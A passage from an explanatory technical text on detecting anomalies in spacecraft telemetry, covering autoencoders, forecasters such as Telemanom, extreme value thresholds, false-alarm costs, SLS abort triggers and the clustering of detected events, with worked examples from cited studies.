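An autoencoder is a reconstructor made of two networks. The encoder turns a stretch of telemetry into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into telemetry. PCA also compresses and rebuilds telemetry, but it uses only straight lines and flat planes. An autoencoder can also represent curved relationships, such as a battery voltage that falls slowly at first and then quickly.

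A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns each stretch into a small cloud of possible codes. *MGADN* (2022), which describes a detector with a VAE as one of its parts, gives the steps:

*μ*, *σ* = encoder(*x*)

*z* = *μ* + *σ* × *ε*

*x̂* = decoder(*z*)

The encoder gives the centre *μ* and width *σ* of the cloud, and *ε* is a random number from a bell-shaped distribution. Since the code *z* differs a little each time, the decoder has to learn to rebuild similar telemetry from neighbouring codes. This makes it harder for the network to memorise an unusual stretch of telemetry by giving it its own code.

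DC-VAE (González et al., 2023) combines a VAE with dilated convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter along the data to combine neighbouring readings, and a dilated convolution combines readings that are further apart. If each layer combines two readings and the gap between them doubles with each layer, four layers cover 16 readings and ten layers cover 1,024. The network can therefore process a long history without going through it one step at a time, as an LSTM must.

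DC-VAE also estimates a standard deviation for each reading, which measures how much the reading normally varies. It raises an alarm when a reading is more than *N* standard deviations from its rebuilt value. If the rebuilt temperature is 21 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.3, a reading of 19 is 6.7 standard deviations away. In a phase when the temperature normally varies more and the standard deviation is 1 degree, the same reading is only two standard deviations away. Kotowski and colleagues tried *N* = 3 and *N* = 5.

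### Why telecommands must be inputs

Suppose controllers send a telecommand telling the thermostat to switch off at 20 degrees. The trace in the table is now correct, but a forecaster that doesn't receive the command as an input still reports two errors per cycle. It also misses the fault if the thermostat fails to respond and keeps heating to 22 degrees, because the readings match the old pattern and the error is zero. With the command as an input, and enough past examples of its effect, a network can get both cases right.

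Telemanom's markers record which module a command concerned and whether the command was sent or received. Together with the channel's own value, they make up 25 inputs for SMAP and 55 for Curiosity. The markers don't include the command's content, so a command to lower the switching temperature looks the same as one to raise it. Hundman and colleagues expected more improvement from better command information than from a better network.

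The ESA team had the opposite problem of too many commands. One mission has 698 different telecommands, which the spacecraft carried out about 1.6 million times. Kotowski and colleagues gave the networks only 11 of these, and only four of the 123 on another mission. Each command appears as a one-sample spike. The team mainly rejected commands that occurred fewer than three times in the training data or never in the test data. This is sensible for training, since a network can learn little from two examples, but a rare manoeuvre may depend on one of the rejected commands.

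The input also has to cover a long enough period. The ESA team resampled the first mission's data to one value about every 30 seconds, so 250 steps cover roughly two hours. If a unit's temperature takes three hours to respond to a command, the input no longer includes the command when the temperature changes.

### Faults that rebuild well and errors that spread

A reconstructor detects faults only if it rebuilds them badly. If the example network could keep eight numbers instead of two, it could copy any eight readings and rebuild the faulty cycle perfectly. Keeping fewer numbers prevents this, but if the network keeps too few, it also rebuilds healthy data badly, which causes more false alarms.

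A network with a short code can still miss a fault that fits what it has learned. Suppose the heater runs two degrees too hot, with temperatures ranging from 20 to 24. The shape is normal and the stored average absorbs the shift, so the reconstruction error is zero. Faults in the training data cause the same problem, as they do with IMS. Kotowski and colleagues therefore trained Telemanom-ESA only on stretches of more than 260 samples without a marked anomaly in any monitored channel, which requires someone to find the anomalies first.

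An error can also spread from one channel to others that share a network. In the earlier PCA example, the pump's healthy speed channel had the same error as its faulty flow channel. The same can happen in a neural reconstructor when several channels share one code. In a forecaster with many inputs, a broken flow sensor can spoil the forecast of pump speed.

Kotowski and colleagues saw false detections spread into many unrelated channels in this way. This matters because engineers look first at which subsystems an alarm involves, then at which channels. In the original Telemanom, each network receives only its own channel and the commands, which largely avoids the problem but also prevents the network from learning that flow should follow speed.

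### Adapting to changing conditions

Like clustering detectors, neural networks need retraining as a spacecraft ages, and retraining can teach them to treat an unnoticed fault as normal. The SMAP pilot retrained its networks every three days.

In 2025, Brancato, Lucchetti and colleagues, in *Towards Adaptive and Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, proposed an alternative without a neural network or a training phase. Their program takes the latest stretch of a channel, searches a window of recent history for the most similar stretch, and uses the distance between the two as the anomaly score. Both windows then move forward. If a slow trend and random noise make up the signal, the expected squared distance is roughly:

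*W* × (Δ*m*² + 2*σ*²)

*W* is the number of samples in the latest stretch, Δ*m* is the difference in trend between the two stretches, and *σ* is the size of the noise. Suppose the noise is 0.5 degrees, so that 2*σ*² is 0.5. A drift of 0.1 degrees adds 0.01, or 2%, which is too little to distinguish from the noise. A jump of two degrees adds 4, making the total nine times as large.

Slow ageing therefore causes few false alarms, but a fault that develops slowly stays hidden too, as it can with monthly retraining. If a fault lasts long enough to fill the window of recent history, its new readings are compared only with its earlier ones.

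### Transformers and pretrained models

A transformer compares all the readings in a stretch and learns which matter for each output. It can connect distant events directly, without passing information through every step in between. Kotowski and colleagues tried two transformer detectors, TranAD and Anomaly Transformer, and got no reasonable results with the default settings. Both programs were designed for evenly spaced data, and Anomaly Transformer gave one overall score without identifying the affected channels. This is weak evidence against transformers, because the team did not tune them and still considers them promising.

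Other researchers train one large model on many kinds of time series and apply it to new data without further training, which they call zero-shot use. These pretrained models mostly reuse the two designs above. MOMENT learns to fill in hidden parts of a series, and TimesFM forecasts. According to *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), Chronos treats a series like text and predicts the next value as a language model predicts the next word. *Towards Foundation Auto-Encoders for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) adapts DC-VAE into a pretrained model of this kind. Its single network covers all the series in a system but processes them one at a time, so it could not detect that a pump's flow no longer matches its speed.

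A model that needs no training data would be very useful for a new spacecraft with no archive. But it would have to infer what is normal for that spacecraft from the recent readings in its input. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that, in industrial data, the forecast error reliably peaks at the boundaries of an anomaly, and concluded that such models are better suited to detecting changes. A likely reason is that the model starts to continue the faulty pattern. After several abnormally short heater cycles, for example, it would predict another.

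*Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) compares pretrained models, without retraining them, on data that include spacecraft series. In *Transferable Deep Learning for Multivariate Spacecraft Telemetry Anomaly Detection*, Unnithan (2026) argues that researchers have tested most earlier designs on altered or unrealistic data, and uses the ESA collection instead.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (2026) tested a general language model, Qwen3, on a satellite's gyroscope anomaly from July 2022. The model received 2,000 seconds of data from 45 channels, with the fault starting halfway through. It promptly raised a continuous alarm at the fault, but without any examples it also raised two false alarms in the 1,000 seconds before. That rate would mean about 170 false alarms a day per satellite. Adding a few examples to the input removed both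 false alarms, while letting the model retrieve stored material led to more. One event and 17 minutes of healthy data are too little to establish a reliable rate for any of these versions.

### Detectors small enough to fly

A detector on board can respond when the spacecraft is out of contact, and it can use measurements that never reach Earth because the radio link is too slow. But spacecraft computers are weak. A typical CubeSat, a small satellite of standard dimensions, has a 200 MHz processor and 16 megabytes of working memory.

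Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, shrank three kinds of detector to fit such computers. One was a forecaster built on Telemanom, with convolutions in place of the LSTM. The other two were classifiers, which learn from marked anomalies. One classifier took the telemetry directly as input, and the other took it as images. For each kind of detector, the researchers trained more than 50 networks with different numbers of layers and filter sizes, then chose one that balanced accuracy against computation. In the table, an operation is one multiplication followed by one addition.

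| Detector | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Working memory | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, original | 99.8% | 72.3% | 0.927 | 2,043 KB | 56.7 million |
| Forecaster, small | 99.9% | 61.6% | 0.888 | 59 KB | 0.35 million |
| Direct classifier, original | 95.3% | 36.9% | 0.724 | 1,606 KB | 56.5 million |
| Direct classifier, small | 91.1% | 16.9% | 0.485 | 122 KB | 0.9 million |
| Image classifier, original | 50.2% | 43.1% | 0.486 | 8,193 KB | 959 million |
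| Image classifier, small | 99.1% | 32.3% | 0.701 | 1,024 KB | 45 million |

The small forecaster needs 97% less memory and 99% less computation than the original, and uses 0.36% of the CubeSat's memory. Its F0.5-score is four points lower, but that score favours precision over recall, and the small version finds about 62 of every 100 events, compared with about 72 for the original. The image classifier improved when it shrank, possibly because a smaller network had less capacity to memorise its training data.

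These results come from a subset of one ESA mission's data with six channels and no telecommands. The memory and computing figures are estimates from profiling software and exclude the forecaster's threshold procedure, which must process batches of past errors. Goetze and colleagues leave energy use and response time for later work.

Koch, Krstova and colleagues report in *On-Board Anomaly Detection on a Flight-Ready System* that an Airbus-led team ran detectors on a real circuit board. Running the networks added at most about a third of a watt to the board's consumption of roughly 5 watts, but accuracy often suffered. An autoencoder for a faulty attitude sensor initially judged 82.5% of samples correctly. Its accuracy fell to 58.9% when the team replaced its weights with whole numbers to make it faster. Training it to account for the rounding raised accuracy to 66.1%, but the network still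 flagged about a third of the normal samples.

The accuracy of a forecaster for an overheating antenna dropped from 92.3% to 81.0% when it ran on the board, perhaps because another part of the circuit interfered with its memory. In the original incident, the antenna was seriously damaged although the temperatures stayed within their limits. Only a larger autoencoder, tested on a simulated meteoroid strike on a solar panel, kept its accuracy of 99.9% on the board.

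## When does an unusual reading become an alarm, and how often is the alarm false?

An alarm sounds when a detector's anomaly score crosses a threshold, and small error rates add up quickly on a large spacecraft. Suppose a spacecraft has 1,000 channels, each channel reports every 30 seconds, and each healthy sample has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold. Each channel gives 2,880 samples a day, so:

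false exceedances per day = 1,000 × 2,880 × 0.001 = 2,880

This assumes that the detector scores every channel separately and that the 0.1% rate holds for all of them. The average is right even if the samples aren't independent, but dependence affects how many separate alarms people see, because one disturbance often pushes neighbouring samples and related channels over their thresholds together.

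Now suppose that engineers have cut this to one false alarm a day. The spacecraft has six real anomalies a year, which is about the average in the ESA collection, and the detector finds all six:

precision = 6 ÷ (6 + 365) = 1.6%

There are about 61 false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only six false alarms a year. If each false alarm came from a single sample, only one sample in about 175 million could falsely exceed the threshold.

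### Thresholds in standard deviations

The simplest threshold uses the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of past scores:

threshold = *μ* + *k* × *σ*

If readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them lie more than three standard deviations above or below the mean. With 2.88 million samples a day, that is nearly 7,800 readings. Fewer than two a day would lie more than five standard deviations from the mean.

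Results on real telemetry are much worse. Kotowski and colleagues tested fixed thresholds of three and five standard deviations on telemetry from two ESA missions. The table shows the results for the first mission, on a subset of six channels and on all 58 monitored channels. Precision includes the correction for time wrongly flagged, and flagging a rare nominal event counts as a correct detection.

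| Threshold | Channels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 6 | 0.1% | 43.1% |
| 5 standard deviations | 6 | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| 3 standard deviations | 58 | below 0.1% | 84.8% |
| 5 standard deviations | 58 | 0.2% | 76.1% |

On six channels, the higher threshold removed most of the false alarms but also more than half of the correct detections. On 58 channels, almost all alarms were false even at a threshold of five standard deviations. The two sets of channels contain different events, so their results are not strictly comparable. But Telemanom-ESA's precision also fell sharply on the same six channels when the team trained it on all 58. Kotowski and colleagues attribute most of the fixed thresholds' false detections to noise and changing sampling rates.

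Engineers can avoid assuming a bell curve by setting the alarm threshold at a quantile of past scores, such as the score that 99.9% of past samples stayed below. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on a detector with two autoencoders, lists this among the standard methods and notes that it relies on training data without anomalies. The method also needs a lot of data. At one sample every 30 seconds, three and a half days give about 10,000 scores, which contain almost no information about a level that healthy data should cross once in a million samples.

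### Telemanom's dynamic threshold

Telemanom, the NASA forecaster, sets a new threshold for each batch of data. In the tests by Hundman and colleagues, each sample covered one minute and each batch 70 minutes, and the threshold came from 2,100 earlier errors, or 35 hours. After smoothing the errors, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the errors.
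2. It lists candidate thresholds from *μ* + 2.5*σ* to *μ* + 10*σ*, in steps of half a standard deviation.
3. For each candidate, it removes all errors above that level and calculates how much *μ* and *σ* fall.
4. It gives each candidate a value and chooses the highest:

value = (Δ*μ*/*μ* + Δ*σ*/*σ*) ÷ (*n* + *r*²)

Here Δ*μ* and Δ*σ* are the falls, *n* is the number of errors above the candidate threshold, and *r* is the number of unbroken runs they form. A good threshold therefore separates a few very large errors, preferably in a single run, from the rest.

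Suppose that, of 100 recent errors, 48 equal 0.8, 48 equal 1.2, one isolated error equals 4, and three consecutive errors each equal 6. The mean is 1.18 and the standard deviation is 0.92.

| Candidates | Errors above | Runs | Fall in mean | Fall in standard deviation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 3 standard deviations (3.5 to 3.9) | 4 | 2 | 15% | 78% | 0.12 |
| 3.5 to 5 standard deviations (4.4 to 5.8) | 3 | 1 | 13% | 61% | 0.18 |

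The lower candidate thresholds remove more of the variation, but their penalty is larger because they also flag the second run. Telemanom therefore sets a threshold above 4 and flags only the run of three.

This method doesn't assume that the errors follow any particular distribution. Hundman and colleagues tested whether their smoothed errors followed a bell curve and rejected that hypothesis for every channel. This is unsurprising because the errors are absolute values, which can't be negative.

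The program looks for the best separation between errors whether or not anything is wrong, so it may flag the few errors that usually stand out even in healthy data. Its 35-hour memory adds to the problem because a normal weekly operation looks new every time.

### Pruning weak detections

Telemanom therefore checks its detections in a second step, called pruning. It lists the highest error from each flagged run, from largest to smallest, and adds the highest unflagged error to the end. Then it calculates the percentage drop from each error to the next. It keeps the runs whose peaks come before the last drop that exceeds a chosen minimum, and reclassifies the rest as nominal.

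In an example from Hundman and colleagues, two flagged runs peak at 0.01396 and 0.01072, the highest unflagged error is 0.00994, and the minimum drop is 10%. The drop from the first peak to the second is 23%, so the larger run remains an anomaly. The drop from the second peak to the highest unflagged error is only 7%, so Telemanom discards the smaller run as too close to ordinary noise.

On 105 labelled anomalies from SMAP and Curiosity, pruning raised precision from 48.9% to 87.5% and lowered recall from 84.8% to 80.0%. These percentages imply that pruning removed about 81 of 93 false alarms and lost five of 89 correct detections. A threshold based on a bell curve reached the same precision but found 70 anomalies, compared with 84 for Telemanom with pruning.

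Pruning reduced recall much more on ESA's data. On the six channels of the first mission, it raised precision from 14.8% to 99.9% but lowered recall from 89.4% to 42.4%. Kotowski and colleagues warn that the method has many settings and that the ones they chose may not suit other missions.

Hundman and colleagues also call their own precision figures too optimistic. They tested only channels that had an anomaly, and only for about five days around it, so anomalies were far more common than in normal operation. The SMAP results imply about ten false alarms in 429,735 one-minute samples, equivalent to 298 days of data from one channel. At that rate, the 700 channels of the SMAP pilot would produce about 23 false alarms a day. The estimate is rough because channels with a history of faults may be less steady than others, but it shows that 85% precision on selected data is a poor guide to the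 number of false alarms in daily use.

### Using confirmed false alarms

Once a detector has run for a while, engineers can use its past mistakes to adjust it. Telemanom gives each flagged run a severity score:

severity = (highest error − threshold) ÷ (*μ* + *σ*)

In the example with 100 errors and a threshold of 4.4, the severity is (6 − 4.4) ÷ 2.1, or about 0.76. If a channel keeps producing false alarms, engineers can set a minimum severity near the highest among them. Hundman and colleagues report that this was important for improving precision. The minimum relies on their assumption that anomalies of similar severity usually don't recur often in the same channel, and real faults less severe than the past false alarms will go unreported.

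The German Space Operations Center uses engineers' corrections to retrain its detector, ATHMoS, which has monitored two radar satellites since 2022 and covers more than 1,000 channels. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an engineer can relabel a detection as nominal. Once someone has verified the new label, the data enter the next training run, which runs overnight for a model of the past month and at the weekend for a model of the past year. Relabelling works only if similar cases are common enough. For rare operations, the team is developing a program that compares each new detection with the relabelled ones and suppresses close matches.

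ATHMoS also gives high priority only to lasting deviations. It examines 90-minute stretches that start every half hour, so each moment falls into three of them. If one stretch crosses the threshold but its neighbours do not, it does not get high priority. As a result, a brief fault might not get high priority either.

Many of ATHMoS's false alarms had causes other than the threshold. The original smoothing method distorted the ends of each stretch of data in channels with a regular cycle and little noise, such as satellite position, and ATHMoS flagged the distortion. A different smoothing filter removed nearly all of these alarms. Counters also caused false alarms until the team used separate measurements for them, such as the largest jump between two values. Helmsauer and colleagues say that ATHMoS has found all relevant anomalies in the periods they analysed. They now concentrate on detections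 that are "mathematically novel but operationally irrelevant", but do not report how many false alarms remain.

### Thresholds from extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events rarer than any on record. Statisticians used it after the North Sea flood of 1953 to work out how high Dutch dikes should be. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) uses it to set the threshold for flagging a reading as an anomaly.

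The method relies on a theorem about the tail of a distribution, meaning its highest values. For most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level follow nearly the same family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution. Engineers can therefore estimate the tail without knowing the shape of the rest:

1. Choose a starting level *u*, usually the score that 98% of past samples stayed below.
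2. Subtract *u* from every score above it to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. This gives a scale *σ*, which measures their typical size, and a shape *ξ*, which measures how slowly the tail thins out.
4. Choose the probability *α* with which a healthy score may exceed the threshold, and solve for the threshold *T*:

*T* = *u* + (*σ* ÷ *ξ*) × [(*p* ÷ *α*)^*ξ* − 1]

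Here *p* is the share of past scores above *u*. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *T* = *u* + *σ* × ln(*p* ÷ *α*).

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 past scores exceed *u* = 2, so *p* is 0.02, and that the fit gives *σ* = 0.5 and *ξ* = 0.1. If *α* is one in 10,000, *p* ÷ *α* is 200, and 200 to the power of 0.1 is about 1.70. The threshold is 2 + 5 × 0.70, or about 5.5.

An estimate of *ξ* from 200 excesses can easily be off by 0.1. The table shows how that error changes the threshold if *σ* stays the same.

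| Chosen probability | *ξ* = 0 | *ξ* = 0.1 | *ξ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2.88 million | 7.5 | 12.0 | 21.9 |

The last row gives the level that would allow one false exceedance a day on 1,000 channels. The estimates differ by a factor of three because the formula extrapolates far beyond the 10,000 scores. A higher starting level makes the theorem's approximation more accurate but leaves fewer excesses to fit, so the estimate becomes less stable.

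### Why the target is not a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The probability *α* applies to single scores, but operators care about alarms. If *α* is 1%, a channel that reports every 30 seconds would cross its threshold about 29 times on a healthy day. Those crossings might form one long alarm or 29 short ones. *FourStat* also describes a variant that fits the highest score in each block of time. If each block is a day, *α* is the probability that a healthy day has at least one false crossing, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

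The formula also assumes that future healthy scores will follow the same distribution as past ones, and Siffer and colleagues further assume that the scores are independent. Telemetry violates both assumptions when a spacecraft ages, changes mode or recovers slowly from a disturbance. Anomalies in the calibration data can push the threshold too high, but cleaning the data too thoroughly also removes harmless extremes and can push it too low.

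The method worked well on artificial data that met the assumptions. For bell-curve noise and a probability of one in 1,000, the correct threshold is about 3.09, and the estimates approached it as more data arrived. On real network traffic, Siffer and colleagues set the probability to one in 10,000 and detected 86% of one type of attack, with a false-positive rate of just under 4%. That rate is much higher than one in 10,000 partly because they applied the threshold to 50-millisecond intervals but then flagged every connection within an alarming interval, including harmless ones.

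For data that drift, they subtract a moving average and apply the threshold to the difference. They tried this on magnetic field readings from NASA's ACE satellite. The readings often spiked above their average in the first 8,000 minutes, and mostly below it after that. The upper threshold stayed high even then, because the program kept all the early spikes in its calculation. Dropping old spikes would fix that, but it would also shorten the record from which the program estimates rare events.

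Researchers still use the method, sometimes with adjustments. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies the threshold by a scaling factor. Unless that factor is 1, the chosen probability no longer matches how often healthy scores should exceed the threshold.

### A test with monthly retraining

Alcarria and colleagues applied extreme value thresholds to two ESA missions without using labels. They retrained each month on the previous month's data, so monitoring could start in the second month of a mission. On an ordinary processor, the computation took about 17 minutes per month for the first mission and less than four for the second.

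For the first mission, they chose an LSTM autoencoder that works on stretches of 64 samples, because the readings varied little and did not form clear clusters. For the second, they chose the combination of PCA, *k*-means and LOF described earlier, because the readings varied more and fell into distinct groups.

| | First mission | Second mission |
|---|---|---|
| Months tested | 161 | 40 |
| Precision | 85.2% | 72.1% |
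| Recall | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| True negative rate | 97.7% | 80.1% |
| Time wrongly flagged per nominal day | 33 minutes | 4.8 hours |

The last row is calculated from the true negative rate. For the first mission, 2.3% of 24 hours is about 33 minutes. For the second, 19.9% is about 4.8 hours, so an operator who checked the screen at a random moment when nothing was wrong would see an active alarm about one time in five.

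A detector can have both this true negative rate and a precision of 72% if its alarms are few and very long, because precision is calculated from the number of alarms and the true negative rate from time. An alarm that starts a day before a real event and overlaps it counts as one correct detection, even though it was wrong for a day. The F0.5-scores of 0.700 and 0.698 match the precision in the table without further correction, which suggests that this precision already includes the penalty for flagged time. In that case, the share of correct alarms before the penalty was about 87% on the first mission and 90% on the second.

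The scores also appear to count rare nominal events as correct detections. The second mission has 613 such events and only 31 anomalies, so high precision there may come mostly from alarms about manoeuvres and resets the operators had planned.

Alcarria and colleagues aimed for 1% of healthy scores to exceed the threshold, but their method wrongly flagged 2.3% of the time on one mission and nearly 20% on the other. They state that the target is not a guaranteed false-positive rate. Two features of their method could explain the gap. The autoencoder's starting level comes from its training data, which a network usually reconstructs better than new data, so the level may be too low for new data. They also merge detections less than six hours apart, and the time in between may count as flagged.

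The threshold also adapts slowly. To prevent sudden jumps, each month's threshold is 5% of the newly calculated value plus 95% of the previous one, and another rule caps any change at 5%. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the spacecraft enters a new phase in which it should be 4. The threshold rises to only 2.1 the next month and about 2.9 after a year, and healthy data could keep crossing it in the meantime.

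Another objection is that Alcarria and colleagues chose their models using statistics from the complete missions, including months that were supposed to be hidden from the detector. They reply that this analysis was purely descriptive and justified using different types of model, and that they did not use it to tune settings or thresholds or to make any decision that depended on labels. They add that, in practice, operators could start with generic detectors, collect some data and then choose a model based on it.

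That would be a fair procedure, but the paper doesn't test it. The choice of model type matters, and a mission's first months may not show whether its data will form clusters later. The generic detectors that would cover this early period also performed poorly in the team's preliminary experiments. The results therefore show how well monthly retraining can work if the right type of model is already known.

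### What false alarms cost operators

ESA's engineers ranked "no false alarms" as their first priority, and Kotowski and colleagues consider a detector with too many of them unusable even if it is otherwise perfect. If an engineer needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm, one a day takes about 180 hours a year. The estimated 23 a day for SMAP would take more than 11 hours every day.

Hundman and colleagues found that even a couple of false alarms can put engineers off a new tool. Engineers already have procedures that work, so a tool that wastes their attention makes their job riskier. According to Kotowski and colleagues, repeated alarms about the same anomaly are nearly as bad, and so are long lists of unaffected channels. Engineers would rather have a detector miss some affected channels than name many irrelevant ones.

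These preferences come from people who operate uncrewed satellites and usually have time to investigate. They also have limit checks and onboard protection that catch many of the faults a detector misses.

### When a missed fault can kill

NASA had to weigh false alarms against missed faults when it designed the escape system for its Space Launch System rocket. An abort trigger is a check that detects a dangerous failure during launch and recommends that the crew capsule separate from the rocket. Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson, in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection*, measured the value of each trigger by how much it lowered the probability of losing the crew. Adding a trigger does not always help, because each one adds a chance of a false abort, which ends the mission and carries a small risk of killing the crew.

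NASA has not released the real figures, but invented ones show how the calculation works. Suppose a certain failure occurs on one launch in 500 and always kills the crew unless they escape. A trigger detects it 90% of the time, and the escape succeeds 80% of the time:

crews saved per launch = 0.002 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.00144

Suppose the trigger also causes a false abort on one launch in 1,000, and one false abort in 20 is fatal:

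crews lost per launch = 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

The trigger saves nearly 29 times as many crews as it kills. But if the failure occurs only once in a million launches, the same trigger saves 0.72 crews per million launches and kills about 70 times as many. When a failure is very rare, a trigger can make the crew less safe even if its false-alarm rate sounds low.

The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the response they trigger. If the crew must escape at once, the capsule's computers start the abort automatically. If there is more time, the rocket sends a warning and the crew chooses when to leave. A false warning does far less harm than a false abort, so engineers can accept more false warnings when a person has time to check them before the fault takes effect.

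For the detector with one false alarm a day and a precision of 1.6%, checking an alarm is worthwhile on average if ignoring a real fault would do harm equivalent to more than about 62 times the work of a check. If a check takes half an hour, that is 31 hours of work, and almost any serious fault on a crewed spacecraft would do more harm than that. But this assumes that people check the sixtieth false alarm as carefully as the first, and that they have the time. A crew of four could manage half an hour a day, but hardly the 11 hours that 23 false alarms would take.

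## What does grouping the detected anomalies add?

Grouping gives people fewer alarms to investigate and helps them find earlier cases of the same problem, but it does not establish the cause. It includes three tasks. Merging joins alarms that belong to one event, such as a pump failure that disturbs ten channels. Clustering puts similar events from different months or years into the same group. Matching searches the archive for events similar to a new one.

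*MTV* (2021), a paper on software for investigating anomalies, describes a satellite company whose operators get about 20 alarms a day. Most are false, and the team can resolve them within a few hours. For each alarm, the operators also check related channels, usually from the same subsystem. If five of the 20 alarms come from one event, the operators may do much of that work five times.

### Merging alarms into events

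One event can cause several alarms because its anomaly score may fall below the threshold for a while and then rise again. With a forecaster, this happens when the faulty readings cross the forecast, since the error is then briefly zero. Dijkstra (2025) ran into this problem with an ESA space telescope in *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in XMM-Newton Telemetry Data*. Three scoring methods produced 57 detections on two nearly identical temperature channels in just over three weeks of telemetry. Joining detections that overlapped or were less than four hours apart left 23.

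PitIA, a detector from the space company GMV, uses a longer gap and merges detections less than six hours apart, according to GMV's *Enhancing Space Operations with Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024). Alcarria and colleagues use the same rule and attribute it to experts at satellite operations centres. If one-minute alarms start at 01:00, 06:00, 11:30 and 20:00, the first three form a single event spanning more than ten hours, because each gap between them is shorter than six hours. The alarm at 20:00 starts a new event.

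This rule works badly if there are many false alarms. Suppose they arrive at random. At one a day, there is a 39% chance that at least one falls within six hours of a brief real alarm and joins its event. At 23 a day, the rate estimated earlier for the SMAP pilot, an average event would contain about 300 alarms and last about two weeks, and a real fault during that time would not show up as a new event.

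Merging alarms only if they also share a channel or subsystem would keep many unrelated alarms apart, but it can split a fault that spreads across subsystems. When the station's cooling loop shut down in 2013, the loss of cooling affected equipment in other systems, so a strict subsystem rule could have split one failure into several events.

No fixed gap suits every fault. On XMM-Newton, faulty commands for testing a new eclipse procedure heated a camera's sensor, and controllers could not return it to its proper temperature until the next eclipse. Dijkstra's program listed this one incident as three detections over four days, partly because of a bug in the merging step. In the ESA data, Kotowski and colleagues count a series of short attitude disturbances as one anomaly if they share an underlying cause, even if the spacecraft behaves normally in between. A program that uses only the times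 of the alarms can't tell whether they share a cause.

### Describing events so that software can compare them

Clustering needs a description of each event, and the choice of description determines which events look alike. Rewicki, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Anomalies in Time*, compared four descriptions on telemetry from EDEN ISS, a greenhouse in Antarctica where researchers studied how to grow food for space crews:

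- the readings themselves, lightly smoothed
- nine simple statistics, including the average, the length of the event, and the size and position of its highest and lowest readings
- a standard set of 22 time-series measures called catch22, which covers properties such as how strongly readings depend on earlier ones
- the output of ROCKET, a program that slides random filters along the readings and records how strongly and how often each one responds

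Comparing readings directly can overstate the difference between two events that have the same shape but different timing. For example, a spike in the third minute might give the readings 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, and the same spike a minute later would give 0, 0, 0, 3, 0. The Euclidean distance between them is √18, or about 4.2, while the distance from either spike to a flat line at zero is only 3.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) solves this by letting one reading match several neighbouring readings in the other series. It fills in a table of costs:

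*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ| + the smallest of *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) and *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)

*D*(*i*, *j*) is the smallest total mismatch from matching the first *i* readings of one series to the first *j* of the other. The last entry in the table is the DTW distance, which is zero for the two spikes.

The same flexibility can hide a difference in duration. The DTW distance between 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 is also zero, although the second spike lasts three times as long. If duration helps distinguish two faults, engineers have to limit the stretching or add duration as a separate measurement.

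### Six events with two causes

The six invented events below come from the coolant pump. A leak makes the measured flow fall slowly. A failing flow sensor can produce the same slow decline or a sudden drop.

| Event | Flow below expected value | Time to develop | True cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40 min | Leak |
| 2 | 32% | 40 min | Sensor |
| 3 | 32% | 42 min | Leak |
| 4 | 30% | 42 min | Sensor |
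| 5 | 60% | 2 min | Sensor |
| 6 | 62% | 2 min | Sensor |

The software uses only the two measurements and counts one percentage point as much as one minute. With two clusters, *k*-means, the method described earlier for finding operating modes, puts events 1 to 4 in one cluster and events 5 and 6 in the other. Only three of the seven pairs of events that share a cluster also share a cause, and the clustering separates four other pairs that share a cause. Using three clusters doesn't help, because the best solution splits the slow events into two pairs, each with one leak and one sensor fault.

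*K*-means also assigns every event to a cluster. A seventh event unlike the others would join the cluster with the nearest centre, and an engineer might mistake it for a familiar problem.

A method called DBSCAN can leave events ungrouped. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of events. An event with at least that many events within the radius, counting itself, is a core event. Core events within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other events within the radius of one of them. The rest stay ungrouped. With a radius of 5 and a minimum of two, DBSCAN finds the same two clusters as *k*-means. With a minimum of three, it leaves events 5 and 6 ungrouped.

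A single radius works poorly when some clusters are much tighter than others. HDBSCAN, a later method, in effect tries every radius. It first replaces the distance between two events with the largest of that distance and each event's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. This pushes isolated events further from the others. As the radius shrinks, large clusters break up and lose members, and HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that survive over the widest range of radii. The user still has to set a minimum cluster size.

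Leaving events ungrouped makes sense for spacecraft because many faults occur only once. Even ESA's engineers marked some anomalies as belonging to an unknown class. But an ungrouped event may be the most important one in the archive, because it could be the first case of a new fault. By contrast, Helmsauer and colleagues at the German Space Operations Center use a variant of DBSCAN to remove obvious outliers from the training data.

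None of these methods can separate the leaks from the slow sensor faults, because on the two measurements each leak is closer to both slow sensor faults than to the other leak. A reading of the coolant level in the tank would help, since the level falls in a leak but not when a sensor drifts.

### Why a compact cluster need not be one fault

Without known causes to compare against, researchers usually judge clusters by their geometry. The silhouette score compares each event's average distance *a* to the other events in its cluster with its average distance *b* to the events in the nearest other cluster:

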